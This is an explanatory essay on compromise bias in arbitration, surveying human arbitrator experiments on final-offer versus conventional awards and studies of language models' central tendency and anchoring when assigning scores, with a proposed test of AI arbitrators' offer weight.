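# Compromise bias in AI advisers and arbitrators, and what final-offer arbitration teaches about it

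## Arbitration, final offers and the use of AI in disputes

In arbitration, a private third person, the arbitrator, settles a dispute by making a decision that binds both parties. Companies use it instead of going to court, and employers and unions use it instead of a strike. *Interest arbitration* sets the terms of a new contract, such as wages. Other arbitrators interpret existing contracts, for instance to decide whether a builder has earned a final payment. The old complaint that arbitrators merely compromise arose in interest arbitration over pay, and a small wage dispute is still the easiest way to understand it.

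### Three ways to end a wage dispute

Management offers a raise of 3% and the union asks for 7%. Talks have stalled.

In mediation, a third person helps the two sides reach their own agreement. The mediator may carry proposals back and forth or suggest a figure, but cannot impose one. The parties may settle at, say, 4.5%, but if they can't agree, the dispute remains unresolved.

In *conventional arbitration*, a third party hears both sides and may impose any award it sees fit, so the raise could be 3%, 7% or 4.2%. In *final-offer arbitration*, each side submits one offer and the arbitrator must choose one of the two without change, so the workers get either 3% or 7%.

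The two kinds of arbitration reward different behaviour. Suppose an arbitrator who had never seen the offers would award 4% based on the facts (pay at similar employers, inflation and the firm's finances). That figure is the *appropriate award*. A conventional arbitrator who splits the difference awards 5% instead. The extra point is *compromise bias*, a shift toward the middle of the parties' positions that the facts do not justify. If the union had asked for 9%, the midpoint would have been 6%, so each point the union adds to its demand raises the award by half a point. Management can likewise lower the award by offering 1%.

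In the same dispute, a final-offer arbitrator would pick whichever offer is closer to 4%. Management's 3% is one point away and the union's 7% is three points away, so management wins and the union gains nothing from its high demand. A demand of 4.8%, or any other below 5%, would have beaten the 3% offer. But the union does not know the arbitrator's figure in advance, and in the theory of final-offer arbitration, that uncertainty determines how far apart the two offers stay in equilibrium.

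A contract usually has more than one open issue. In final-offer arbitration, the arbitrator then chooses either one side's whole package or one side's offer on each issue separately. Choosing issue by issue allows some compromise, since the arbitrator can accept one side's offer on wages and the other's on holidays.

### Stevens's proposal

By the 1960s American employers and unions often used conventional arbitration as a substitute for strikes, and critics complained that it was harming the bargaining that came before it. Parties stayed far apart because they expected the arbitrator to split the difference, and the party with the less reasonable position did better. In response, the labour relations scholar Carl Stevens proposed in *Is compulsory arbitration compatible with bargaining?* (1966) that the arbitrator should have to choose one side's offer. Under this rule, a party that goes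 to arbitration risks losing everything in dispute, and it can avoid that risk by settling. The rule is meant to bring the offers closer together and to keep most disputes from reaching the arbitrator.

Three terms from this debate recur in the research on arbitration.

The *chilling effect* occurs when parties become less willing to make concessions because they expect an arbitrator to decide if talks fail. If the employer offers 3%, a union that expects the arbitrator to split the difference has reason to stay at 7%, since moving to 6% during the talks would lower the midpoint from 5% to 4.5%.

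The *narcotic effect* is an increase in parties' chance of using arbitration because they have used it before. If the effect is real, going to arbitration in one round makes a town and its police union more likely to go again in the next than if they had settled, given the same people and grievances.

The *contract zone* is the range of settlements that both parties prefer to arbitration. If the union would accept 4.5% or more to avoid the cost and risk of a hearing, and management would pay up to 5.5%, the zone runs from 4.5% to 5.5%.

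Final-offer arbitration has spread well beyond its first setting. Many American public employers and their unions use it for contracts, and Major League Baseball uses it for certain players' salaries, which is why it is nicknamed "baseball arbitration". Chile wrote it into its labour law in 1979 for special cases of collective bargaining. In 2020 Australia's government chose it for disputes over what digital platforms should pay news publishers.

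### Models that advise, mediate and draft awards

People used software to handle disputes long before language models. eBay, for example, built a partly automated online system for disputes between buyers and sellers. The scholars Ethan Katsh and Janet Rifkin called such technology the "fourth party", which supports or replaces the human third party. Schwartz-Maor and Rabinovich-Einy, in *The Roles AI Is (and Should Be) Playing in Dispute Resolution*, describe how language models have extended this idea. Parties and their lawyers use them to judge the strength of a case and plan a strategy. Some judges have used them on their own initiative, although most courts still avoid decisions made by AI.

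The simplest role for AI in a dispute is to advise one side. The American Arbitration Association (AAA), a large American provider of arbitration, offers a tool for this called the Resolution Simulator. The association's June 2026 article *The AAA® AI Arbitrator* describes it as a single-party tool that produces a non-binding simulated decision, for use in planning and in preparing a settlement. According to the law firm Dechert, the simulator uses the same AI reasoning as the association's AI arbitrator. If so, a party could presumably check for compromise bias by simulating a decision with a claim of $200,000, and again with a claim of $300,000 on the same facts, to see whether the larger claim leads to a larger award. Unions in the 1960s had to learn this about their arbitrators slowly, from past awards and gossip.

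A model can also mediate. Schwartz-Maor and Rabinovich-Einy report 2024 research in which language models were rated highly, compared with humans, for choosing how to intervene in a dispute and for wording the message. Those ratings concern tact more than settlement figures. In a Wolters Kluwer blog post from May 2025 or earlier, *AI can now resolve commercial disputes. Is the world ready?*, the founder of an experimental AI mediation service describes prompts that lead a model through a summary of the dispute, the possible outcomes at trial, the probability of each and an expected value (each outcome multiplied by its probability, then summed). The model then suggests a settlement. He reports that in twelve anonymised disputes, the model's figure fell within 10% of the actual settlement.

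Twelve out of twelve is striking but weaker evidence than it looks, because the author carefully refined the prompts before he got this result and does not report testing the finished prompts on a separate set of disputes. A negotiated settlement is also itself a compromise, so a model with a strong bias toward the middle might predict settlements very well. A close match with what parties accept therefore cannot show that a model would reach the award that the facts support.

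### What the AAA's AI arbitrator decides

The third role, drafting the award, is the closest to arbitration itself. The American Arbitration Association (AAA) opened its AI arbitrator on 3 November 2025, according to its announcement, *AAA-ICDR® AI Arbitrator Now Available for Documents-Only Construction Cases* (2025). At first it was available only for construction disputes. According to the association's product page, *AI Arbitrator*, it is now available for commercial disputes too, provided that the case has two parties and is decided on documents alone, without a hearing. Both parties must opt in, and if either declines, the case goes to ordinary AAA arbitration.

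According to the American Arbitration Association, the parties first file position statements with their evidence and legal authorities. The model summarises the claims, the exhibits and the law, and each party checks the summary of its own material. The model then produces an account of the whole case, with a timeline and a list of key issues, and the parties may comment on it. Next, the model summarises and analyses the key issues, with a human arbitrator editing and giving feedback, and it drafts a proposed award. The arbitrator revises the draft as needed and issues the final award. After commenting on the account of the case, the parties see only the final award, not the model's analysis or draft.

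The American Arbitration Association's *Your Questions Answered About the AAA AI Arbitrator* says that AI alone decides no case, so a human formally decides every one. But it also says that the model analyses the evidence, applies the law and drafts an award with citations to the record. The reviewer therefore starts from a complete decision with a sum of money in it, and people who have just seen a number tend to shift their own estimate toward it, which psychologists call *anchoring*. If the draft leaned toward the middle, some of that bias could well survive the review. How much would depend on how often the arbitrators change the sum and by how much, but the product page reports neither.

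It also does not report how many cases the system has handled. It advertises cost savings of 35–45% and 20–25% faster resolution for both commercial and construction cases, but its FAQ attributes such savings to early results in construction disputes. Without a case count, readers cannot tell how large a sample these percentages are based on.

Bloomberg Law's *American Arbitration Association Introduces AI Settlement Tool* (2025) reported that the developers trained the model on more than 1,500 construction awards and refined it with experts' help. Training on real awards probably helps the model reason like an arbitrator. If the arbitrators who wrote those awards tended to split the difference, the model may also have learned to do the same. That is also an inference, since the model could equally have learned to reject inflated claims.

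### The Quebec award

In April 2026 the Quebec Superior Court ruled on a case in which an arbitrator had relied on AI without the parties' consent, *Association des ressources intermédiaires d'hébergement du Québec (ARIHQ) v. Santé Québec* (2026). A company that runs a residence for adults in care had claimed about 1.2 million Canadian dollars in back payments from a public health authority. The authority gave its final refusal in November 2021. The company's association filed a formal notice of disagreement in August 2024, although the governing agreement allowed only 90 days. The arbitrator dismissed the claim as too late, and the company and its association asked the court to annul his award.

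They succeeded because of his citations. Nobody could find the scholarly article he quoted. Three court decisions in his footnotes and an arbitral award he cited did not exist, and the reference numbers for the decisions led to unrelated cases. He cited no other authorities for his own reasoning, as distinct from his summary of the parties' arguments. The Quebec Superior Court concluded, on the balance of probabilities, that he had delegated his authority and failed to check the result. It annulled his award and ordered the parties to choose a new arbitrator within 60 days.

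The court inferred the use of AI from the false citations. The judge rejected the health authority's objection that such a finding needed expert evidence. He also limited the ruling, saying that an award might stand if the arbitrator's use of AI was slight or concerned a lesser issue. The law firm Mayer Brown's *Canadian Court Annuls Arbitral Award for Delegation to AI* (2026) calls the case the first publicly reported annulment of an award over AI-generated reasoning. The ruling may influence courts abroad because the Quebec provision closely follows the New York Convention, the main treaty on the enforcement of foreign awards, as Wolters Kluwer's *ARIHQ v Santé Québec* points out.

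The AAA's service differs from this case because its parties have agreed to the use of AI. Parties to an arbitration choose a particular person and may expect that person to make the decision. Arbitration Matters' *Québec*, a commentary on the judgment, argues that they are equally free to entrust part or even all of the decision to an AI system, and that a party who had agreed to this would have very little room to challenge the award. It also quotes guidance from the Chartered Institute of Arbitrators, a professional body, which tells arbitrators not to hand legal analysis to AI where this could influence the decision. The AAA's model does this kind of analysis, but with the parties' consent.

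The Quebec case doesn't show whether the arbitrator was biased toward compromise, because a claim is either in time or out of time, with no middle position to choose. The judgment does show how hard it would be to correct such a bias through the courts. Under Quebec law a court may not review the merits of an award, and the Quebec Superior Court restated that even a surprising or legally questionable decision stands if the procedure was sound. A database search can expose an invented precedent, but not an award of 5% where the facts supported 4%, which looks like ordinary judgment.

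### Three separate questions

It is easy to run together three questions about AI and compromise, and an answer to one does not settle the others.

To test whether language models tend toward the middle of the parties' demands, a researcher can hold the facts of a dispute fixed, change the demands and see whether the model's figure changes with them. A single award near the midpoint is weak evidence of compromise bias, because the facts may support that figure.

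While nobody knows about such drift, it distorts awards one at a time. Once lawyers learn of it, they have a reason to inflate every demand and hold back concessions in negotiations, which is the chilling effect that worried the critics of the 1960s. The habits of a model that serves thousands of disputes might be easier to learn than those of any human arbitrator, but until someone runs the experiment, we have to rely on evidence from human arbitration.

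A final-offer rule prevents the arbitrator from choosing a compromise between the two offers, which removes the most obvious reward for exaggeration. It also changes the model's task to choosing between two texts, which introduces different errors, such as a preference for whichever offer comes first. The arbitration service Kleros has tested models on consumer claims in which they had to pick a side. A model could be good at picking a side but poor at naming a fair number, or the reverse.

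## How to tell whether an arbitrator splits the difference

If most of a hundred wage awards fall near the midpoint of the two sides' offers, that doesn't prove the arbitrators split the difference. Arbitrators who never looked at the offers could have made the same awards.

### Why awards land in the middle anyway

Suppose an arbitrator ignores the offers and would award 4% on the facts, and both sides can roughly predict this. Management has no reason to offer more than 4%, and the union has no reason to ask for less, so they might submit offers of 2.5% and 5.5%. Her award of 4% is then the exact midpoint. Farber (1981), in *Splitting-the-Difference in Interest Arbitration*, argued that parties are likely to place their offers around the award they expect, so awards near the midpoint are misleading evidence of splitting.

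Adding the facts of each case to the analysis is of limited help, because the arbitrator hears evidence that is missing from the researcher's data. Suppose a witness shows that a town is losing police officers to its neighbours. The union already knew this and asked for more because of it, and the arbitrator awards more for the same reason. In data that omit this fact, the award seems to follow the union's demand, although the fact raised both. Bazerman and Farber (1983), in *Arbitrator Decision Making*, concluded that awards in real cases cannot show whether the offers themselves influence the arbitrator.

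Records of real cases also leave out the offers that parties are afraid to make. Gibbons (1988), in *Learning in Equilibrium Models of Arbitration*, imagines an arbitrator who splits the difference between reasonable offers but ignores unreasonable ones. Parties who know this make only reasonable offers. The arbitrator therefore splits the difference in every recorded case, and an outsider would wrongly conclude that an extreme demand would have helped the party making it.

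An experiment that changes the offers while the facts stay fixed avoids all of these problems.

### Offer weight

Bazerman and Farber put the question into a formula:

award = g × appropriate award + (1 − g) × [d × management's offer + (1 − d) × union's offer]

The number g, between 0 and 1, is the weight on the facts. The *offer weight*, 1 − g, is the share of the award that the offers determine once the facts are fixed. The number d divides the offer weight between the two sides, and at d = ½ the arbitrator treats them equally. An arbitrator with g = 1 ignores the offers, while one with g = 0 and d = ½ splits the difference exactly.

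Suppose the facts support a 6% raise, the offers are 4% and 10%, g is 0.5 and d is ½. The midpoint of the offers is 7%, so the award is half of 6 plus half of 7, or 6.5%. If the union instead asks for 14% on the same facts, the midpoint rises to 9% and the award to 7.5%, so the union gains one percentage point by asking for more.

The midpoint rose by two points and the award rose by one, so the offer weight is 0.5. This response to a changed offer, with the facts held fixed, measures compromise bias.

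If g were fixed, there would be no limit to the gain from exaggeration, since every four points added to the demand would raise the salary by another point. Bazerman and Farber thought it more realistic that g grows with the gap between the offers. An arbitrator has little reason to depart from what the parties have nearly agreed on, but when they are far apart, at least one offer looks unreasonable and the arbitrator relies more on the facts. Bazerman and Farber wrote this as g = 1 − exp(a + b × gap) and estimated a at −0.08 and b at −14.4, with a gap of five percentage points entered as 0.05.

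They worked out what this would mean for a union when the facts point to 6% and management offers 5%:

| Union's demand | Weight on the facts (g) | Award |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.55 | 6.7% |
| 15% | 0.78 | 6.9% |
| 20% | 0.89 | 6.7% |

Going from 10% to 15% gains the union 0.2 points, and going on to 20% loses them again. Management can also respond. If it cuts its offer to 2% when the union asks for 15%, the formula gives about 6.4%, less than the union would have got by asking for 10% against management's original 5%. (The paper prints 5.1%, which leaves out the offers' share of the award.)

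A test that uses only one very large demand can mislead, because an arbitrator who disregards a demand for 20% may still give a lot of weight to offers of 5% and 8%.

### Twenty-five invented disputes

To estimate these weights, Bazerman and Farber needed arbitrators to decide disputes in which the offers were unrelated to the facts. They mailed 584 packets to the members of the National Academy of Arbitrators and to people who had attended a regional meeting of the American Arbitration Association. Sixty-four practising arbitrators, with an average of 886 past cases of all kinds, sent back usable answers.

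Each packet contained the same 25 one-paragraph disputes over wages for the coming year. Seven things varied from case to case, each at five levels:

- the inflation rate, from 7% to 15%
- the typical raise in comparable contracts, from 6% to 14%
- the local wage for similar work
- the workers' present wage
- the firm's finances, from "terrible" to "excellent"
- management's final offer
- the union's final offer

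Across the 25 cases, each level of one factor appeared exactly once with each level of every other factor, so a high union demand was no more common when the facts favoured the union.

Case 18 concerned a radio and broadcasting company in a town of 102,000 people. Its workers earned $8.44 an hour, against $8.31 for similar workers locally and $8.23 in the industry nationally. Inflation was 11%, comparable raises were about 8% and the company's outlook was fair. Management offered 1.4% and the union asked for 13.2%. The arbitrators' average award was 7.9%, which is close to the 7.3% midpoint but closer to the comparable raises. It is also closer to the estimate of the appropriate award for this case, which leaves the offers out and came to a little over 8%. The average award alone therefore doesn't show that the arbitrators split the difference.

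For every case, the arbitrators gave both the raise they would award if free to choose and the offer they would pick under a final-offer rule. *The General Basis of Arbitrator Behavior* (Farber and Bazerman, 1984) analysed both sets of answers, 1,522 usable responses in all. The earlier paper used only the raises freely chosen by the 59 arbitrators who completed every case.

In that earlier analysis, arbitrators considered both the facts and the offers rather than simply splitting the difference, and they gave the facts more weight when the offers were further apart. At the average gap of 6.75 points, the facts had a weight of 0.65 and the offers 0.35. The weight on the facts was 0.24 when the offers were only 1.3 points apart and 0.84 when they were about 12 points apart.

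About a quarter of the free awards (389 of 1,522) exactly matched one of the two offers. Because the researchers had set the offers without regard to the facts, both offers in some cases were far too low or far too high. Many arbitrators then awarded the offer nearer to what the facts supported, although they were free to go beyond it. Others went further, and 196 awards fell outside the range of the offers.

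These awards make the offer weight hard to estimate. In their second paper, Farber and Bazerman assumed that a different process produces awards on or outside the offers. They used such awards only as a sign that the appropriate award lay at or beyond the nearest offer. The weight on the facts is then 0.750 + 1.69 × gap, or about 0.86 at the average gap, which leaves an offer weight of 0.14. I treat 0.14 as a low estimate of the offers' total influence, because an arbitrator who stops exactly at an offer has let it influence the award.

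The comparison between the two rules is firmer. Farber and Bazerman assumed that under the final-offer rule an arbitrator picks whichever offer is closer to the appropriate award, and they used the choices to estimate that award. Over the 25 cases, it averaged 9.5% when estimated from the final-offer choices and 9.4% when estimated from the free awards. (They measured raises on a logarithmic scale, which runs slightly below ordinary percentages.) The two estimates differed by more than chance would explain in only four cases. A strict statistical test still showed a small difference in how arbitrators weighed the facts under the two rules, mainly in the weight they gave to a firm's poor finances.

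Farber and Bazerman acknowledge that some of this agreement may come from the study's design. Each arbitrator chose between the final offers immediately after writing down an award of their own choosing for the same case, and few people would then pick the offer further from their own figure.

### Real police disputes with altered offers

Bloom (1988), in *Arbitrator Behavior in Public Sector Wage Disputes*, thought the invented cases were too strange to show how arbitrators normally behave. In real arbitration, awards rarely fall outside the offers, and arbitrators can learn from the offers because the parties choose them in light of the facts. He also objected that excluding awards that matched or fell outside the offers removed many of the decisions the offers had influenced most.

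His own experiment used the records of four police pay disputes in New Jersey. While preparing them, he noticed that the parties' arguments never pointed to one precise figure, and the same brief could support a demand for 8% or 10%. So he prepared three versions of each file, identical except for the final offers, and sent different versions to different arbitrators. He mailed out 527 exercises and received 55 decisions.

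In North Bergen, offers of 0% and 9% (midpoint 4.5%) produced an average award of 4.3%. Offers of 3.5% and 9% (midpoint 6.25%) produced 5.7%, and offers of 0% and 14% (midpoint 7%) produced 7.0%. Across all four towns, the award rose by 0.88 percentage points for each point added to the midpoint. Once Bloom accounted for the offers, which town's facts the arbitrator had read had no detectable effect on the award. He concluded that arbitrators tend to split the difference, although only eight of the 55 awards were exact midpoints.

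That is a much larger offer weight than Bazerman and Farber found, but it comes from groups of three to seven arbitrators. The standard error is 0.28, so the data are compatible with a weight from about 0.3 to 1.4. That range just includes the earlier estimate of 0.35 but not 0.14. The towns also differed, with a response of 0.37 in Mount Olive and 1.38 in Mahwah. Bloom found no sign that arbitrators gave more weight to the facts when the offers were far apart.

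Both experiments show that changing the offers changes the awards even when the facts stay the same. The size of the effect is still unclear, and the results may differ partly because the effect itself differed between the experiments. Bloom's offers were plausible and came with arguments, so his arbitrators had better reason to take them seriously. His arbitrators were also unpaid, which may have led them to average the two offers because it was quick.

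The arbitrators in Bloom's study each wrote a paragraph explaining the award, and almost all of them justified it by the facts. Their explanations did not reveal that the awards followed the offers. Bloom suggests that the arbitrators did weigh the facts, but so differently from one another that the effect looked like random noise in the combined data. Whether or not Bloom is right, well-argued reasons are poor evidence that an arbitrator, or a model that drafts awards, is free of compromise bias.

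### Why arbitrators resemble one another

New Jersey's arbitration law allowed a test outside the laboratory. From 1977, police unions and towns that could not agree on pay went to conventional arbitration if both sides wanted it, and otherwise to final-offer arbitration. The same panel of arbitrators handled both. *Models of Arbitrator Behavior* (Ashenfelter and Bloom, 1983) compared the results for 1978 to 1980.

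A final-offer arbitrator never states a preferred raise, but one can be inferred from many choices. If arbitrators pick the closer offer, the employer wins whenever the arbitrator's preferred raise is below the midpoint of the two offers. Ashenfelter and Bloom could therefore estimate the average preferred raise from how often employers won at different midpoints. For 1980, their estimate from 109 final-offer cases was 8.27%, and the average award in that year's 32 conventional cases was 8.26%. The 1979 figures were about as close. The 1978 figures were further apart, at 7.4% and 6.6%, but not far enough to rule out a common standard.

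The comparison also showed that unions won almost three-quarters of the final-offer cases in 1980 because they had asked for little, not because arbitrators favoured them. Offers that year averaged 5.7% from employers and 8.5% from unions. The midpoint, 7.1%, was more than a point below what arbitrators preferred, so the average union offer was closer to their preference.

The match is weaker evidence against splitting. Nobody had recorded the offers in the conventional cases, so Ashenfelter and Bloom could not control for them. If those offers were evenly spaced around the expected award, arbitrators who split every difference would have produced the same average. The match also sometimes failed when they added local incomes, taxes and municipal debt to the analysis. Bloom later wrote that the method was not a particularly strong test of splitting.

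The New Jersey data support the view that arbitrators are roughly *exchangeable*, meaning that the parties can expect a similar distribution of awards whoever decides the case. The way parties choose arbitrators would help to produce this. Kong, Silveira and Tang describe the New Jersey procedure in *Risk and Information in Dispute Resolution*. The state draws seven names at random from a panel of about 60. Each side strikes up to three names and ranks the rest, and the arbitrator with the best combined ranking gets the job. Employers would strike anyone known for high awards and unions would strike anyone known for low ones, so the arbitrators who keep getting work would be those whose awards are similar to everyone else's.

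*Arbitrator Behavior* (Ashenfelter) shows that the usual selection process leads to exchangeable decisions in the limit. Arbitrators can also anticipate this. *Examing arbitrator exchangeability in Major League Baseball* (Marburger, 2018) describes the hypothesis that arbitrators who want to be hired again deliberately make their decisions resemble those of other arbitrators.

Exchangeable arbitrators still disagree about particular cases. In the 25-case experiment, awards for the same dispute typically varied by about 1.75 points around their average, and every arbitrator picked the same final offer in only two cases. Exchangeability also doesn't rule out compromise bias, because a whole panel may share it. Giving something to both sides is a sensible way to avoid being struck from the next list. In Farber and Bazerman's model, which is built on this idea, an arbitrator loses future work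 by straying too far from the facts or from either side's offer.

The selection process also depends on both sides knowing which arbitrators to strike. Egan, Matvos and Seru, in *Arbitration with Uninformed Consumers*, studied disputes between consumers and financial firms, where the firms know far more about the arbitrators than the consumers do. In their model, arbitrators compete to be chosen and all end up slanting toward the industry, so arbitrators who are alike are not necessarily neutral.

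### Commercial awards

That work on consumer disputes measures which side arbitrators favour, not whether they split the difference. The wage experiments do measure splitting, but their results may not carry over to commercial claims. Both sides in a wage dispute usually accept that there will be some raise, whereas the respondent in a commercial dispute often denies owing anything, so the lower "offer" is zero.

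If few commercial awards fall near half of the sum claimed, arbitrators are not following a crude rule of splitting the difference, but they may still have a large compromise bias. Suppose a builder claims $300,000, the owner offers nothing and the evidence supports $60,000. An arbitrator with an offer weight of 0.3 awards 70% of $60,000 plus 30% of the $150,000 midpoint, or $87,000. The owner pays $27,000 too much, but the award is only 29% of the claim, so a count of awards near half would miss the bias.

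The count can also include awards that aren't compromises. If a claim has two equal parts and the claimant proves only one, half is the right award.

### Splitting, learning and uncertainty

The right comparison can show that an award follows the offers, but not why it does. An arbitrator can also reach an award midway between the offers without following them.

Some arbitrators may simply split the difference. According to Bloom, they would do so because it looks fair, helps them get hired again and takes less work than studying the evidence. Such an arbitrator responds to any change in the offers, even one that plainly has nothing to do with the case.

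Other arbitrators may learn from the offers, as in Gibbons's model, where the parties know things about the workplace that the arbitrator does not. If unions ask for more when their case is stronger, a demand for 8% is evidence of how strong the case is, and an arbitrator who takes it into account may make a better award. But Bazerman and Farber point out that parties who know this will shade their offers, which makes the evidence less reliable. In an experiment with arbitrary offers, there is nothing to learn from them, but an arbitrator used to learning from offers in real cases will still respond to them. Bloom suspected that arbitrators are not very good at noticing when offers carry no information.

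An arbitrator may also be unsure what the facts imply. Suppose police in neighbouring towns received raises of 4%, comparable private workers received 8%, and she finds the two comparisons equally convincing. If she awards 4% or 8%, she is equally likely to be right or four points off. If she awards 6%, she is two points off either way. When large errors do disproportionate harm, 6% is the better choice. Its expected squared error is 4, against 8 for either extreme. If the offers are also 4% and 8%, this sound award falls exactly on their midpoint.

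Changing one side's offer distinguishes an arbitrator who relies only on the evidence from one who splits the difference. If the union raises its demand to 10% and the evidence stays the same, the first stays at 6% while the second moves to 7%. An arbitrator who learns from offers might move too, unless told that the new demand came from a random number generator.

### The same test for a language model

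None of these experiments involved a language model, so the following design is an inference from the work on human arbitrators. A model is easier to test than a person in one respect, because it can decide the same case many times in separate conversations with no memory of its earlier decisions.

1. **Write the cases.** The researcher prepares at least 25 disputes whose facts point to a number. Some should be single paragraphs like Bazerman and Farber's and others full files like Bloom's, since the two formats gave such different results. The facts should be new, because a model may have met the published examples in training.

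2. **Ask for an award without showing the offers.** Fifty answers to each case, each in a new conversation, give an average and a spread. The average is the model's own version of the appropriate award, which Farber and Bazerman could only infer. It may be a bad reading of the facts, but it is the right baseline for measuring the pull of the offers.

3. **Add offers and move both of them together.** If the baseline is 6%, the researcher compares offers of 4% and 10% with offers of 5% and 11%. The midpoint rises by one point and the gap stays the same. If the average award rises by half a point, the offer weight is 0.5. Offers of 3% and 13% have the same midpoint as 5% and 11% but a wider gap, so comparing those two pairs shows whether the model gives less weight to offers that are far apart.

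4. **Exaggerate one side's offer.** The researcher keeps management at 4% and raises the union's demand from 10% to 14% and then to 20%. This shows whether exaggeration pays, and at what point it stops paying. Doing the same with management's offer shows whether the model treats the two sides equally. Half of the prompts should state the union's position first and half management's.

5. **Change what the offers mean.** In some runs the prompt says that a random number generator produced both offers. A model that still follows them is not learning anything about the dispute. In other runs an unrelated number replaces the offers, to check for simple anchoring.

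6. **Ask for a final-offer choice in a separate conversation.** With management at 4%, the researcher raises the union's offer in small steps until the model switches to management. If it switches at 8%, the midpoint at that moment is 6%, which is the appropriate award implied by its choices. This can be compared with the baseline from step 2, and the model has not just committed itself to a figure, as Farber and Bazerman's arbitrators had.

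7. **Report the results case by case.** Fifty answers about one dispute are still evidence about one dispute, and the difference between Mount Olive and Mahwah shows how much an average can hide. All the answers also come from a single decision-maker, so a different model, or a new version of the same one, needs its own test.

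## When a language model must name a number

A language model that has to produce a figure can drift toward the middle in two ways. It can show *central tendency*, a rater's habit of avoiding the ends of a scale. It can also anchor on numbers in the file, and in a dispute the most prominent of these are usually the parties' demands.

### The middle of the scale and the middle of the demands

Suppose a compensation scheme allows awards from zero to $100,000, and the facts of one case support $70,000. The claimant asks for $95,000 and the respondent offers $65,000. Both figures are above the scale's midpoint of $50,000, and the midpoint between them is $80,000.

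If central tendency moves the award a fifth of the way from the right figure to the middle of the scale, the model awards $66,000, which is $4,000 too low. If anchoring moves it a fifth of the way from the right figure to the middle of the demands, the model awards $72,000, which is $2,000 too high. A model with both biases would award $68,000, which is closer to the right figure than the award with central tendency alone.

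If both sides add $5,000 to their figures, the anchored award rises to $73,000, while the award under central tendency stays at $66,000. The offer-weight test, which changes the offers and keeps the facts fixed, would therefore detect anchoring but miss central tendency.

In many commercial claims, a pull toward the middle of the parties' demands is hard to tell apart from a pull toward the middle of the scale. If the claimant asks for the maximum of $100,000 and the respondent offers nothing, both midpoints are $50,000.

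The difference matters because claimants gain by exaggerating only if the model is anchoring. Central tendency favors weak claims, so even a worthless one would bring in $10,000 in this example. Many claims for money have no upper limit, so it is unclear what scale, if any, a model would use for them.

### Scores that avoid the ends

*Auditing Multimodal LLM Raters* (Zhang, Elluri and colleagues, 2026) tested for central tendency in detail, using a medical task. To screen for cognitive impairment, clinicians ask patients to draw a clock showing ten past eleven, and score the drawing from 0 (not recognisable as a clock) to 5 (accurate). The researchers gave 597 such drawings, with a description of each score, to GPT-5, GPT-5.4, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 4 Sonnet. They chose about 100 drawings at each score, so a model that scored like the clinicians would have used all six scores about equally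 often.

GPT-5 was the most accurate of the four. It was off by 0.67 points on average, and 92% of its scores were within one point of the human score. But of the 97 drawings that deserved a 0, it gave 57 a 1. Of the 100 that deserved a 5, it gave 60 a 4 and only 22 a 5. Gemini and Claude showed the same pattern more strongly.

Some of this is unavoidable, because a drawing that deserves a 5 cannot get a 6, so every error at the top of the scale is toward the middle. An image model that Zhang and colleagues trained on the human scores is a fairer comparison because it faced the same limit. It erred toward the middle on 25.6% of the drawings, compared with 34.0% for GPT-5. Part of that gap probably reflects GPT-5's lower overall accuracy, so its tendency to err toward the middle may be fairly modest.

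GPT-5 also gave a 5 to 26 of the drawings that deserved a 4, which is more 5s than it gave to the drawings that deserved them. Zhang and colleagues conclude that the model can give top marks but tends not to when a drawing deserves them. GPT-5 would also produce these numbers if it could not tell the two groups apart.

The models' scores clustered at 1 and 4, one step short of the extremes, rather than at 2 and 3. In a dispute, a model with this habit might rarely dismiss a claim outright or grant it in full, yet never split it down the middle.

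Zhang and colleagues tried two changes to the prompt. They added 30 scored drawings, five for each score, in case the model needed examples of what a 0 or a 5 looks like. Separately, they removed all medical language, in case it was making the model cautious.

| What GPT-5 received | Average error | Correct when the true score was 0 | Correct when the true score was 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scoring guide only | 0.67 | 35% | 22% |
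| Scoring guide and 30 examples | 0.56 | 41% | 52% |
| Scoring guide without medical language | 0.82 | 37% | 5% |

The examples helped a lot at the top of the scale but little at the bottom. Removing the medical language made the scores worse. A separate set of 386 drawings from Thailand produced the same pattern of errors. Zhang and colleagues suspect that models learn in training to avoid extreme ratings, from human raters who do the same, but they did not test this.

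Other models misuse a scale without drifting to its middle. For *Multimodal Large Language Models as Synthetic Participants in Video-Based Studies*, Shrestha, Jiang and colleagues (2026) asked 673 American adults to rate how stimulating they found short videos, on a scale from 1 to 7. They then gave two models the same videos and a profile of each viewer, and asked them to predict that viewer's ratings. The people's ratings averaged 3.51. Qwen 3 Omni's predictions clustered near the scale's midpoint of 4 and averaged about 3.9, while Gemini 3 Flash's averaged 2.66. Reversing the order of the labels did not remove Gemini's downward shift. A model that erred downward in this way when setting damages would favour respondents, whatever the midpoint was.

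Qwen's predictions also varied less than the people's ratings, with a standard deviation of 0.82 against 1.43. Shrestha and colleagues count this as central tendency, but a forecaster who knows little about a person ought to stay close to the average. Qwen's predictions correlated only 0.24 with the real ratings. With that correlation, the most accurate forecasts would have had a standard deviation of about 0.34 (0.24 times 1.43), so Qwen's were, if anything, too spread out. Better evidence of central tendency is that Qwen's predictions gathered closer to the middle of the scale than to the people's average rating.

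Showing the models three example viewers or asking them to reason step by step reduced the bunching. But the step-by-step reasoning also pushed both models' averages further down, so a prompt that reduces one error can make another worse.

Vera Pichardo (2026) also reports compressed ratings in *Measuring Self-Rating Bias in LLM-Generated Survey Data*, but the evidence is weaker. Two language models converted written survey answers into ratings, and their errors varied about four times less than those of a method that matched each answer to sample statements. That could simply mean the models were more accurate. In a separate comparison, they gave the expected rating 83% to 87% of the time, compared with 65% to 67% for the matching method.

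### Numbers already in the file

Software companies often use one language model to judge the output of another, and the judge may receive the score from an earlier round along with the text. Kapetanovic, Altwlkany and colleagues tested whether the earlier score changes the new one in *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems* (2026). They wrote 20 tasks, each with one fixed answer, including summaries, code reviews and short fiction. Eight models scored the answers from 0 to 5, with 4 as the pass mark.

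In one version the model received only the task, the answer and the scoring guide. A second version added that the answer was a revision. A third also gave an attempt number and a "prior score", which was a random number below 4. The experiment took 192,000 calls to the models.

Seven of the eight models scored the same answers lower when the prompt included the random score. Claude 4.5 Sonnet's scores fell by 0.71 points on average and GPT-4.1's by 0.41, while Llama 3.1 8B's scores barely changed. The share of answers that passed fell by 22 percentage points under Claude's scoring and by 14 under GPT-4.1's.

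These figures do not isolate the effect of the number itself. The third version also contained the attempt number, and mentioning a failed earlier attempt may lower a score by suggesting that the work is poor. Kapetanovic and colleagues acknowledge this and say that separating the effects would require a version with an irrelevant number in the same place.

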